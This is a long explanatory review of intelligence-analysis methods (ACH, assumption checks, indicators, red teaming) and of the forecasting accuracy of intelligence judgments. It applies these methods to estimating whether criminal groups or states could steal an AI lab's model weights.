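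Most later tests of whether ACH reduces bias have been unfavorable or found no effect. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In a 2020 trial by Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students assessed whether a suspect was guilty and chose which further questions to ask. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and both rated his guilt about the same. Only around a third of the trained students said they had used the ACH matrix. Cheikes and colleagues describe an older test, by Folker in 1999, in which ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but made no difference on another.

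Analysts may have less of this bias than Heuer supposed. In a study published in 2024, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets read completed matrices with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. The researchers had designed the matrices so that each participant's choice of hypothesis showed which method they had used. About 66% weighed evidence for and against, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on evidence against, as ACH prescribes. When the researchers then lowered the credibility of some items, nearly everyone who had weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with three of the nine who had relied only on evidence against.

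However, those matrices already had the ratings filled in. In the Iowa experiment, the bias arose when participants rated the evidence themselves, a stage the Dutch exercise skipped. The Dutch results are therefore good evidence that analysts will usually interpret a fairly rated matrix fairly, but much weaker evidence that they will rate the evidence fairly themselves.

In the same 2024 research, which tested 161 staff and students at a British university, people who saw the hypotheses as rows and the evidence as columns were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. Heuer's layout, with hypotheses across the top, did no better than plain paragraphs. The researchers suggested that it is easier to read along a line and finish one hypothesis before starting the next. Nobody had yet repeated this with analysts, and the study's table, with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, was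 easier than most.

### Evidence that might be wrong

Every figure in the tribe experiment was exact and true, but Karvetski and Mandel wanted evidence more like what analysts get. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and had them judge six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check expressed in words, such as "likely", and two informants with Admiralty Code ratings of A1, C3 or F3.

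Participants first gave the probability they attached to each term and rating. Because no case had a correct answer, the researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person's own figures implied. For example, someone might read "likely" as 75%, trust an F3 informant 55% of the time and trust an A1 informant 95% of the time. In one case, the background check indicates that the suspect is likely a street artist, the F3 informant agrees, and the A1 informant calls him a gang member. The first two items put the chance that he is a street artist at 79%. The A1 report cuts it to 16%, so this person should be 84% sure that the suspect belongs to a gang.

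Participants using ACH came no closer to their own implied probabilities than the others did. Both groups again gave answers that added up to more than 100%, and both were far too cautious. Their implied probabilities were on average 33 points from an even chance, but their own answers, once corrected to add up to 100%, were only 13 points from it. The ACH group also treated uninformative evidence as informative. A report with an even chance of being true should not change the probability of either hypothesis, but in the matrices it had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable report.

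The researchers had hidden three mirror-image pairs among the six cases, swapping the roles of "gang member" and "street artist" within each pair. A consistent person would give the same answers with the labels exchanged. The ACH group's answers differed by 0.22 on average and the other group's by 0.18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Agencies usually expect structured methods to make judgments more consistent, but these results don't support that. Participants had read only a single slide about ACH, though, and might have done better with proper training.

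One cause of inconsistency is that analysts use the scoring scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count mildly against the hypothesis that a state cannot steal a lab's weights, and that three reports count more strongly against the hypothesis that the lab detected a theft and kept quiet. All three score the first hypothesis −5. For the second, the analyst who uses −2 freely gives −6, one who uses it twice gives −5, and one who reserves it for near-proof gives −3, so each ranks the two hypotheses differently even though they agree about the evidence.

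In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) gave mock analysts two attributes that always occurred together, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to count both, and pointing out the overlap more clearly made them double-count more often. They probably copied the pattern of ratings from one row to the other because the rows looked alike. An analyst who knows that several reports trace back to one intrusion should therefore merge their rows before rating them.

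Participants in the same experiment judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities became less coherent afterwards, and averaging the group's answers worked better on the judgments they made before using it.

### The case for a better verdict

Stephen Coulthart reached a different conclusion in a 2017 review of research on structured techniques, writing that ACH was "found to be effective" and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami rejected this because the samples were tiny, some studies had no control group or a poor one, and nearly all measured bias but not accuracy. They also thought the results were equivocal at best, since the *Iowa* experiment, the most careful of the early ones, found no benefit for actual analysts.

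Their complaint about control groups is fair. *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of 25 students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. All of them used ACH, either on paper or in software, so the trial is better evidence about the software than about the method. The two groups considered about the same number of hypotheses and the same amount of evidence. The students liked ACH and rated it 4.1 out of 5 for how much it could help analysts do their jobs.

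In a companion test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and then a second with the software. They considered more hypotheses with it and expected it to improve their reports. But they all used it second, after some practice, and some questioned its scoring.

The more rigorous trials came after Coulthart wrote, and their results contradict his conclusions. However, Mandel worked on the tribe experiment, its 2019 follow-up and both experiments with mock analysts, so their results are less independent than those of four separate teams would be. Whitesmith's experiment and the one with law students are therefore more useful as confirmation.

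Defenders of ACH also object that real intelligence problems look nothing like a tribe with known percentages. Mandel and his colleagues agreed that their task was artificial but saw no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. Their reply is convincing about weighing evidence but less so about generating hypotheses, because researchers supplied the hypotheses in all the controlled trials with reported designs. Heuer thought analysts often went wrong because they never considered the right answer. The reservists' extra hypotheses are weak evidence that ACH helps with this, since there were only six reservists and all of them used the software second.

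### Language models in the matrix

Since 2025, researchers have begun to use language models for parts of this work. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that finds evidence relevant to two opposing judgments, rates each item against both and shows the results in a matrix. In one demonstration, about US dependence on China for magnets over the next five years, much of the evidence described problems that would exist whichever judgment was right, so it did not help to choose between them. An analyst would want to learn this early, and a model can go through far more documents than she can. But the evaluation consisted of worked scenarios and expert feedback, so it did not test whether analysts reach better conclusions with the tool.

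In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the neglected first stage, thinking up the hypotheses. They took 988 cases from sources such as accident reports and financial analyses, removed the conclusions, and had 15 models propose explanations worth investigating. Another model then compared the proposals in pairs. Proposals from three of the models ranked above the explanations drawn from the original documents. Letting the models use structured analytic techniques, including ACH, had effects that varied by model.

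These rankings measure how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, with some checks against human experts, and a plausible list can still omit what happened. Even so, it takes an analyst very little effort to ask a model for explanations she has missed. She should be more careful about letting it rate the evidence, because a wrong rating in one cell looks just like a sound one, and the trials with people give no reason to think the scoring would catch it.

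### Judging an attacker without an answer key

Nobody can score an estimate about a theft of model weights the way the researchers scored judgments about the tribes. There are no population shares to start from, the analyst has to come up with the hypotheses, and the attacker may be planting false evidence. The last difference is the most serious, because Heuer devised ACH for cases of deception and the tribe experiment ruled deception out. In the graffiti cases the informants might be wrong, but the participants knew how reliable each one was supposed to be.

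An analyst can check whether her probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose she rates the four hypotheses about the missing theft one at a time and gives 25% to "cannot do it", 70% to "can, but has not", 35% to "did it undetected" and 20% to "detected, kept quiet", for a total of 150%. The unadjusted figures imply a 55% chance of a theft. Dividing each figure by the total reduces that to 37%, and subtracting the same amount from each reduces it to 30%. Division was slightly more accurate on the tribe problem, but she cannot determine by experiment which correction is right here. She would be safer estimating the probability of any theft first, and then splitting it between the two theft hypotheses. This keeps the number of theft hypotheses from inflating the estimate.

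A lab could also borrow the mirror-image test by giving its threat team the same invented incident twice, some weeks apart, with the names and surface details changed. If the two estimates differ by 20 percentage points, a reader should not make much of the difference between 15% and 25% in the team's real estimates.

Having two or three colleagues make separate estimates before comparing them would probably reduce the error further, with little extra work. But averaging can mislead when the event is rare. Averaging many careless answers would give each of the four hypotheses about 25%, and so a 50% chance of theft with no evidence for it. This danger didn't show up in the tribe problem because its correct answers were all fairly moderate.

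The matrix is still worth filling in to identify which facts are informative. Analysts who used ACH were much better at this, and a security team needs to know it when deciding which logs to keep or which question to put to a government contact. The trials give an analyst no reason to prefer the count of minuses to her own overall judgment when estimating a probability, and she would do better to start from a base rate, even a rough one.

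## Assumption checks, indicators and other structured techniques

ACH is only one of the structured techniques that US agencies teach. The best-known handbook, CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (March 2009), is for analysts who judge the capabilities and intentions of foreign groups from incomplete and ambiguous information. It covers three kinds of technique. Diagnostic techniques make an analyst's assumptions and arguments easier to see, contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives. Agencies do not always use a technique's name in the same way. The Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to an earlier edition of the CIA handbook, repeats a technique only where DIA analysts use or interpret it slightly differently.

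Six of these techniques bear directly on what an attacker can do.

### What "no criminal group can take the weights" takes for granted

In a *key assumptions check*, a team writes down a judgment it already holds and lists everything that must be true for the judgment to stand, including points so familiar that nobody mentions them. For each one, the team considers the evidence for and against it, and whether it used to be true but no longer is. The team then produces a short list of the assumptions essential to the judgment, noting how sure it is of each and what would show that the assumption had failed.

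Suppose a lab's security team plans only against states because it believes that "no criminal group can take the weights". This assumption needs to be more specific before the team checks it, because it doesn't identify the lab, model or period. A better version is "no criminal group can copy the complete weights of our best model during 2027". This is a claim about ability, so it doesn't depend on whether criminals want the weights, but it does depend on at least four other things.

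| Assumption | How it might fail | Indicator that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No insider helps | An employee with access copies the files or sells a login, so the group needs little skill of its own | A seller on a criminal forum offers a login to the weight store, and the lab confirms that it works |
| No less-protected copy exists | Complete copies sit in backups, on test machines, or with a cloud provider or outside evaluator | A search finds a complete set of weights outside the protected store |
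| Criminal skill stays at today's level | Groups get better tools, including AI systems that find and exploit software flaws | Testers with ordinary criminal skills and AI tools on public sale copy a dummy file of the same size out of a replica of the lab's network |
| No state helps | A state lends a gang its tools or access | Investigators find a state's unpublished attack tool in a gang's break-in |

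The lab can search for a less-protected copy straight away, and it should do that before anyone argues about the other rows.

The assumption about skill is the most likely to go out of date. AI systems have been getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a gang can rent that ability instead of recruiting people who have it. Published tests on simulated networks with nobody defending them overstate what a gang could do against an alert security team. Other published tests use models that refuse harmful requests, which understates what a gang could do with a model whose refusals had been removed. The replica test in the table checks the assumption more directly, but the team would have to repeat it after each major model release. Any judgment that relies on this assumption should also carry a date and name the models the team considered.

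The team can put rough numbers on the check. Suppose it gives the assumptions about insiders and state help a 90% chance each of holding all year, the one about copies 80% and the one about skill 70%. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%. A failed assumption doesn't by itself put the weights within reach, since a gang may never find a stray copy, for example. If there is a one-in-three chance that the failure of one or more assumptions opens a workable route, the chance that some group can take the weights at some point in the year is about 18%. That is "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale, a much weaker claim than "no criminal group can".

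*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA assessment that took much the same approach. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they weighed the evidence, noted gaps and considered what would follow if the assumption were wrong. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, how much the conclusion depended on it, and any dissenting views. The RAND researchers thought the assessment would help specialists most and would probably not suit a senior reader who wanted one most likely outcome. A lab's security staff could use the whole table above, but the board probably needs only the revised sentence and the weakest assumption.

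When assumption checks fail, it is usually because analysts list the assumptions and stop there. Many of the National Intelligence Council papers that Artner and colleagues examined opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. Teams also tend to miss assumptions that all their members share, so it helps to bring in an outsider.

### Indicators that somebody can observe

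The right-hand column of the table is a start on the second technique, *indicators*. Analysts choose developments that matter, such as a criminal group acquiring the means to steal the weights. For each one, they list events they would expect to see if it were happening and would not expect otherwise. They then assign someone to check the list on fixed dates. The result is a watch list and a record of which items have changed since the last check.

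One CIA assessment that Artner and colleagues read used indicators to track the spread of a certain form of instability, at the request of senior policymakers. The analysts drew the indicators from statistical modelling and academic case studies. The RAND researchers point out the weakness of this approach: indicators come from precedents, which the next case may not resemble. This is a serious problem for the theft of model weights, which has hardly any precedents.

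Vague wording is the more common failure. The RAND researchers found some indicators so general that an analyst would struggle to detect or measure them. "Growing criminal interest in AI" is too general because it will always seem true. "A gang's extortion site lists files whose names and sizes match our weight files" is specific enough to check.

Long lists of indicators also produce false alarms. Suppose a team watches ten independent indicators, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in a given quarter for innocent reasons. The chance that at least one appears is about 65%. A team that reacts to every one will soon stop taking the list seriously. It would do better to decide in advance which indicators justify action alone and which matter only in combination. A quarter with no indicators doesn't rule out theft, since a thief who avoids detection also avoids setting off most indicators.

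### Checking the sources again

In a *quality of information check*, analysts review the sources behind an existing judgment. They identify the few that the judgment depends on and check whether anything independent supports them. They also look for reports that the originator has since corrected or withdrawn, and for reports they set aside earlier that now look more relevant. They then revise their account of the sources and often change their confidence level.

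For the claim about criminal groups, the team might find that its belief depends on one security company's two-year-old statement that gangs lack the skill. The check usually fails when analysts grade each source separately and so miss circular reporting. It can also come too late, because once a judgment has appeared in three annual reports, people start to cite the reports as evidence for it.

### Arguing the other side, or thinking like the attacker

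In *devil's advocacy*, one person or a small group is assigned to challenge a judgment that nearly everyone accepts. The advocate picks the assumptions that look weakest, rereads the evidence for signs of error or deception, and writes the best case for a different conclusion. The original team should have to answer that case.

Devil's advocacy often fails because everybody knows the advocate is playing a part. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred. A team that has heard and dismissed a half-hearted objection may feel it has tested its view. Someone at the lab who really thinks a gang could take the weights will probably make a better advocate than a colleague assigned to the role.

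*Red team analysis* has several meanings. In the 2004 intelligence reform act, it was close to devil's advocacy. At AI companies, it often means attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The CIA uses the term for analysts working out what an adversary would do from his point of view. They assemble people who know how he lives and thinks, write down the questions he would ask himself, and draft the plan or memo he might write. A team studying a criminal group this way would start with its money, its members' skills, its fear of arrest and the buyers it knows.

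The danger is *mirror imaging*, in which analysts assume that other people would make the same choices they would. A lab's engineers, asked to write the gang's memo, may produce an elegant plan for moving a terabyte out of the network unseen. A real gang might instead threaten an employee, or steal customer records because it already knows how to sell them. The memo can suggest routes the team had not considered, but it is not evidence that any gang has thought of them.

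### A disaster that probably won't happen

*High-impact/low-probability analysis* starts with an event that analysts think is unlikely but would do great harm, such as a gang copying the weights and publishing them. The analysts define the event exactly, then work out several plausible paths to it and what could trigger each one. One path might begin with a contractor in debt, another with a flaw in the software the lab uses to manage its servers. For each path, the analysts list indicators and the measures that could block it. From the resulting set of paths, a lab can see which measures would block more than one.

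The technique does not produce a probability, and inferring one from it can mislead readers, because a detailed story feels more likely than a bare statement of the same event. Estimates can also rise if analysts rate each path to the event separately, as happened with the four tribes in the ACH trial. The team should first estimate the probability of the whole event, then divide it among the paths.

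### Who uses them

Many analysts do not use these techniques. For his doctoral research, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. One in three of those surveyed said they never used structured techniques. Even if the 80 were a random sample, the true share at that agency could be from about 23% to 44%, and other agencies may differ.

Analysts' use of the techniques correlated with their training (0.41) and with how much value they saw in them (0.23), on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The second correlation was barely statistically significant. These results do not show that training leads analysts to use the techniques, because those who already like them may be more likely to sign up for courses.

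The complaint Artner and colleagues heard most was that the techniques took too long, especially for reports with short deadlines. Nearly everyone they interviewed said many analysts thought so. Supporters replied that using the techniques early saves time later, when colleagues edit a paper and negotiate its wording. The objection has some force for a lab in the middle of an incident, but a yearly assessment of who could steal the lab's model weights leaves plenty of time for an assumptions check.

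### Sixty-three finished reports

Artner and colleagues also looked for the techniques in three small samples of finished intelligence and judged the papers against the tradecraft standards in the 2007 version of ICD 203.

| Sample | Papers | Papers using a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4, two of them only in a box or appendix |
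| CIA and DIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Of the 18 papers in the last column, ten used alternative scenarios, which describe several ways events might go. Three used indicators and one used an assumptions check. The researchers reported no use of ACH, devil's advocacy or red team analysis. Some analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them, though the researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since nearly all of those included a note on their research methods.

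The 18 papers were clearly better at presenting alternatives, and somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at logical argument. Most of the others projected current trends forward to a single outcome. Structured techniques made no visible difference on some other standards. Few papers of either kind consistently described how reliable their sources were, and whether a paper stated confidence levels depended more on which agency wrote it than on whether it used structured techniques.

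The researchers examined transparency and breadth, but not whether the judgments were accurate. Even on transparency the comparison is weak, because a paper built around scenarios contains alternatives by definition, and analysts may choose scenarios for questions that are already open-ended. Artner and colleagues called the project a pilot and warned against applying its results to intelligence products in general. All 18 papers also dealt mainly with what might happen in future, whereas whether a criminal group could take the weights today is a question about the present that somebody could in principle answer. The researchers suggested that assumption checks might clarify the reasoning on such questions, but they had no examples to judge by.

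### A looser structure

If analysts skip the techniques because they are rigid, a looser version might help more. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of working through invented cases in a web application. Some participants reasoned without help, some followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and some used TRACE, the team's own tool, which supported their reasoning but let them choose the order. The participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. TRACE users produced higher-quality reasoning than the other two groups.

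The result favours flexibility, but it has limits. The researchers were testing a tool they had designed themselves, and few of the participants were likely to be trained analysts. The fixed-order technique was not quite ACH, since it had no matrix and counted supporting evidence. Some participants in the comparison group could write comments on their source documents, which affected 40 cases. An earlier article by Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) also found that a light structure worked better than a rigid one, but it came from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. Both publications emphasise the quality of reasoning, and a well-argued report can still reach the wrong answer.

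### Swapping one bias for another

The case for structured techniques rests largely on their design. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, quoted by Artner and colleagues, argue that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, objected that agencies had adopted most techniques on this basis, believing they must be better than nothing, and had made little effort to test them.

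*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) mainly argues that a technique can be worse than nothing if it overcorrects. Errors of judgment come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, but the designers of the techniques usually guard against only one of each pair. Suppose an assumptions check moves a team from 90% to 70% sure that no gang can steal the model weights. The check has corrected the team if its 90% judgments normally turn out right only 70% of the time, but has made it underconfident if they turn out right 90% of the time. Mandel and his colleagues cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident, and for such analysts more doubt would make the problem worse.

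Chang and colleagues also questioned whether breaking a problem into parts reduces random error. Each part needs its own judgment, and small errors can add up. In the check on criminal groups, the four estimates gave a 45% chance that every assumption would hold. The result would have been 27% if all four had been ten points lower and 72% if all four had been ten points higher. A single overall guess might have varied less. But errors in different directions would partly cancel, and a team that sees the parts separately can tell which one it disagrees about.

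Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will occur. That is a fair defence of a paper that only describes possibilities, but it does not cover an assumptions check that changes a stated likelihood, because the new likelihood is a prediction and can be right or wrong.

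A lab's threat team could test with little effort whether these checks improve its estimates. Each member would write down a probability before and after each check. The theft question may never get a clear answer, but others will, such as whether hired testers will reach the weight store this quarter or whether a search will turn up a stray copy. After a few dozen such questions, the team could see whether its estimates were more accurate before or after the checks.

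## How accurate intelligence judgments have been and what improves them

The usual way to score a team's written probabilities is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An analyst who gives an event an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

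Suppose four analysts forecast the same ten events. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the other five does.

| Analyst | Probability for each of the first five | Probability for each of the other five | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |
| D | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

A is perfectly *calibrated* because the events she called 80% likely happened 80% of the time. C is overconfident and D is underconfident. B is also perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but his forecasts are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The ability to separate them is called *discrimination*.

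The average Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for calibration error. The variance is the share of events that happened times the share that did not, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A's score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16, and C's is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.18. Comparing scores from different sets of questions is risky because the variance depends on the events, not on the analyst. If only 2% of the events in a set happen, an analyst who knows nothing about them can score 0.02 by answering 0% every time.

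### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Alan Barnes had his Canadian analysts put a number beside each probability word, so their forecasts could be scored. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) used 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

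The average Brier score was 0.074, which equals the variance in outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Discrimination accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best human forecasters in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

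The remaining error came mainly from underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspected that professional caution was the cause, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials and know the consequences of a mistake on an important issue.

Consistent underconfidence can be corrected afterwards. Mandel and Barnes converted each probability to odds and raised the odds to the power of 2.2, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. A forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 92% (about 11 to 1). This *recalibration* cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A cruder version, which moved each forecast to another point on the unit's nine-point scale, cut it to 4.6.

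The effect on the Brier score is smaller than those figures suggest. Recalibration in this form leaves discrimination unchanged, so the score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes also chose the power of 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, and it would probably work less well on new ones. They advised other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records first. Readers who have learned that a unit is too cautious may already be adjusting for it, in which case the forecasts would be corrected twice.

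The correction would be dangerous to apply to threats against AI developers. It turns a 10% chance into 0.8%, and the version for the unit's own scale turns 10% into zero. This does little harm to the average score over 1,514 ordinary political forecasts, but a lab that treated a 10% chance of losing its weights as zero might cancel the work that would have prevented the loss.

Some forecasts were too vague to score. About 16% of the unit's unconditional forecasts had no number because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. The average score rose to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes counted the forecasts without numbers as 50%, and to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial credit, but both scores are still good. The analysts also wrote their own forecasts as part of their normal work, so the questions may have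 been easier than ones an outsider would have set.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy questions explained the good results. They took 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and translated the probability words into numbers, but they could score only 2,013 because the other 1,609 (44%) were worded too imprecisely. The scored forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Skill was just as good among the key judgments, a report's most authoritative statements, as in the whole set.

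### What US agencies know about their own record

Sherman Kent wrote that officials often asked estimators for their "batting average", and that "no question could be more legitimate—and none could be harder to answer". According to *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (2016), an article in the CIA's journal, Kent and his deputy Abbot Smith led one of the first attempts to measure estimators' accuracy. Regular scoring never became the norm. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021), Mandel and Irwin reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and noted that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy, and so did not know which biases their analysts had.

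Few sets of US intelligence estimates have been scored for accuracy, and those sets are small. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) examined ten open-source products, including the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. It found the forecasts reasonably calibrated, in that events happened more often when the language was stronger. The products expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers had to infer the probabilities. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) developed this method, in which several people read a passage and estimate the probability it implies. The average is a fair reading of the text if their estimates are close together, but widely different estimates mean the passage did not really make a forecast.

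Researchers later used a similar method to compare 41 classified reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, with a prediction market that US agencies run on a classified network. Analysts trade shares in possible answers to each question, using points instead of money, and a share's price serves as the group's probability for that answer. The researchers turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then estimated the probability the reports implied for each question. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the outcomes than the five analysts' estimates.

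The readings also greatly overstated how often events would happen. Of 29 events that the readers thought a report put at around 30%, only one occurred. Of the 24 they thought it put at around 70%, eight occurred. This error differs from the Canadian analysts' underconfidence and is more relevant to threat assessments, which also describe events that may never happen.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, re-analysed the data and thought the comparison was unfair to the reports. The readers gave their own forecast on each question before reading the report and an updated one afterwards.

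| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

By the scores in the third row, the reports did no better than someone who always answers 50%. But Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they attributed to the reports, so they probably did not keep the two separate. The five readers also varied widely in skill, with average scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended partly on who read them.

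The five readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, without help from a crowd. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. The reports may therefore have been useful even where their forecasts were poor or unclear. Mandel concluded that the study could not show whether the market was more accurate. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the conventional way, with some analysts using the seven terms of ICD 203 and others using numbers.

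### Training, teams and a tournament

The best evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from a public tournament that US intelligence agencies funded through their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the volunteers made about 199 events over two years. These forecasters were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

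*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* covers thousands of forecasters over three years of the tournament. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points overall, and both rose at about the same rate as information came in. Training reduced overconfidence and working in teams improved accuracy. Together they brought overconfidence down to about 1 point.

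These gains came under conditions that favour learning. Each question had a deadline and a clear answer, and forecasters found out how accurate they had been. Analysts in the classified market also get this feedback, and unlike most analysts they can choose which questions to answer and when to update. The market probably attracts people who like making numerical forecasts and are good at it, which may explain some of its success.

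An agency could improve its forecasts through training, teams and, once it has a record of past forecasts, recalibration. Averaging the answers of the fifty British analysts in the tribe experiment also improved accuracy.

### Whether the standards make judgments more accurate

None of these studies tested ICD 203 itself. The simplest test would be to score reports against the tradecraft standards, score their forecasts against events, and see whether reports that follow the standards more closely make more accurate forecasts. The test would need consistent tradecraft scores, which a single reviewer does not provide.

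In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 raters use a checklist based on ICD 203 to score 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Although the raters had been trained, their individual scores were unreliable. Average scores from groups of raters had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report.

A few extra raters help so much because averaging their scores reduces noise. Suppose half the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between reports, and the rest is noise. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging three raters' scores raises the share that reflects real differences to 75%, and averaging six raises it to 86%. Most of the gain comes from the second and third raters. But adding raters cannot remove an error they all share, such as a preference for confident prose.

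Marcoci and colleagues measured whether raters agreed, and left whether high-scoring reports were correct for later research. The track records above don't include tradecraft scores, so they can't be used to check this either. The 41 US reports are a reason for doubt, because analysts from several agencies wrote them while the 2007 version of the directive was in force, and the readers' estimates of their forecasts were still badly calibrated. But the reports may have been clearer to officials who knew the subject than to the five readers.

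Like the structured techniques, the directive could even reduce accuracy if it made overcautious analysts more cautious. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complained in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the agencies' approach to tradecraft also pays virtually no attention to random error.

The rule on likelihood terms probably improves accuracy the most, though indirectly, by making forecasts easier to score. If analysts had written "likely" or "very unlikely" instead of "might", Mandel and Barnes could have scored many more of the forecasts in their second study, and the analysts could have learned from the results. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found that many people in the US agencies preferred critical review to measurement. They argued from experience in other fields that experts who only review their own work often draw the wrong lessons.

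### Forecasting thefts that nobody may see

The Canadian analysts forecast political events whose outcomes an outside expert could usually look up. Estimates of theft from AI labs are much harder to score, for three reasons.

Estimates of the threat to AI developers are hard to check because there are very few events to check them against. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of theft at a particular lab at 5% and another puts it at 15%. If the years are independent, the chance of five years without a theft is 77% under the first estimate and 44% under the second. Five years without a theft would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than 2 to 1, and by then the lab will have changed its models, its network and probably its advisers.

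Undetected thefts bias the scores as well as adding noise. Suppose the true chance of theft is 10% per lab per year, and somebody detects and reports three thefts in ten. Over 100 lab-years (such as ten labs for ten years), there would be ten thefts, but the record would show only three. The table shows two forecasters' scores against the truth and against that record.

| Forecast for each lab-year | Brier score against all ten thefts | Brier score against the three on record |
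|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| 3% | 0.095 | 0.029 |

Suppose two forecasters estimate the yearly chance of a theft at an AI lab. One says 3%, and the other correctly gives a higher figure because some thefts go undetected. Since 3% of lab-years contain a known theft, the first forecaster appears perfectly calibrated on the public record and the second gets a worse score. Both scores also look far better than they would if undetected thefts were counted. A longer record with the same detection rate would only make the wrong forecaster's lead more convincing.

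If the detection rate were known, dividing the recorded rate by it would give the true rate, and 3% divided by 0.3 is 10%. In practice the detection rate has to be guessed. A guess of 60% gives a true rate of 5%, and a guess of 10% gives 30%. A lab can learn something about its detection rate by having its own testers copy out dummy files and counting how often the security team notices. A top-priority state operation would probably be harder to notice than the testers, so the result is better treated as an upper limit. False alarms make the corrected rate too high. If one of the three recorded thefts had never happened, the same correction would give about 7% instead of 10%.

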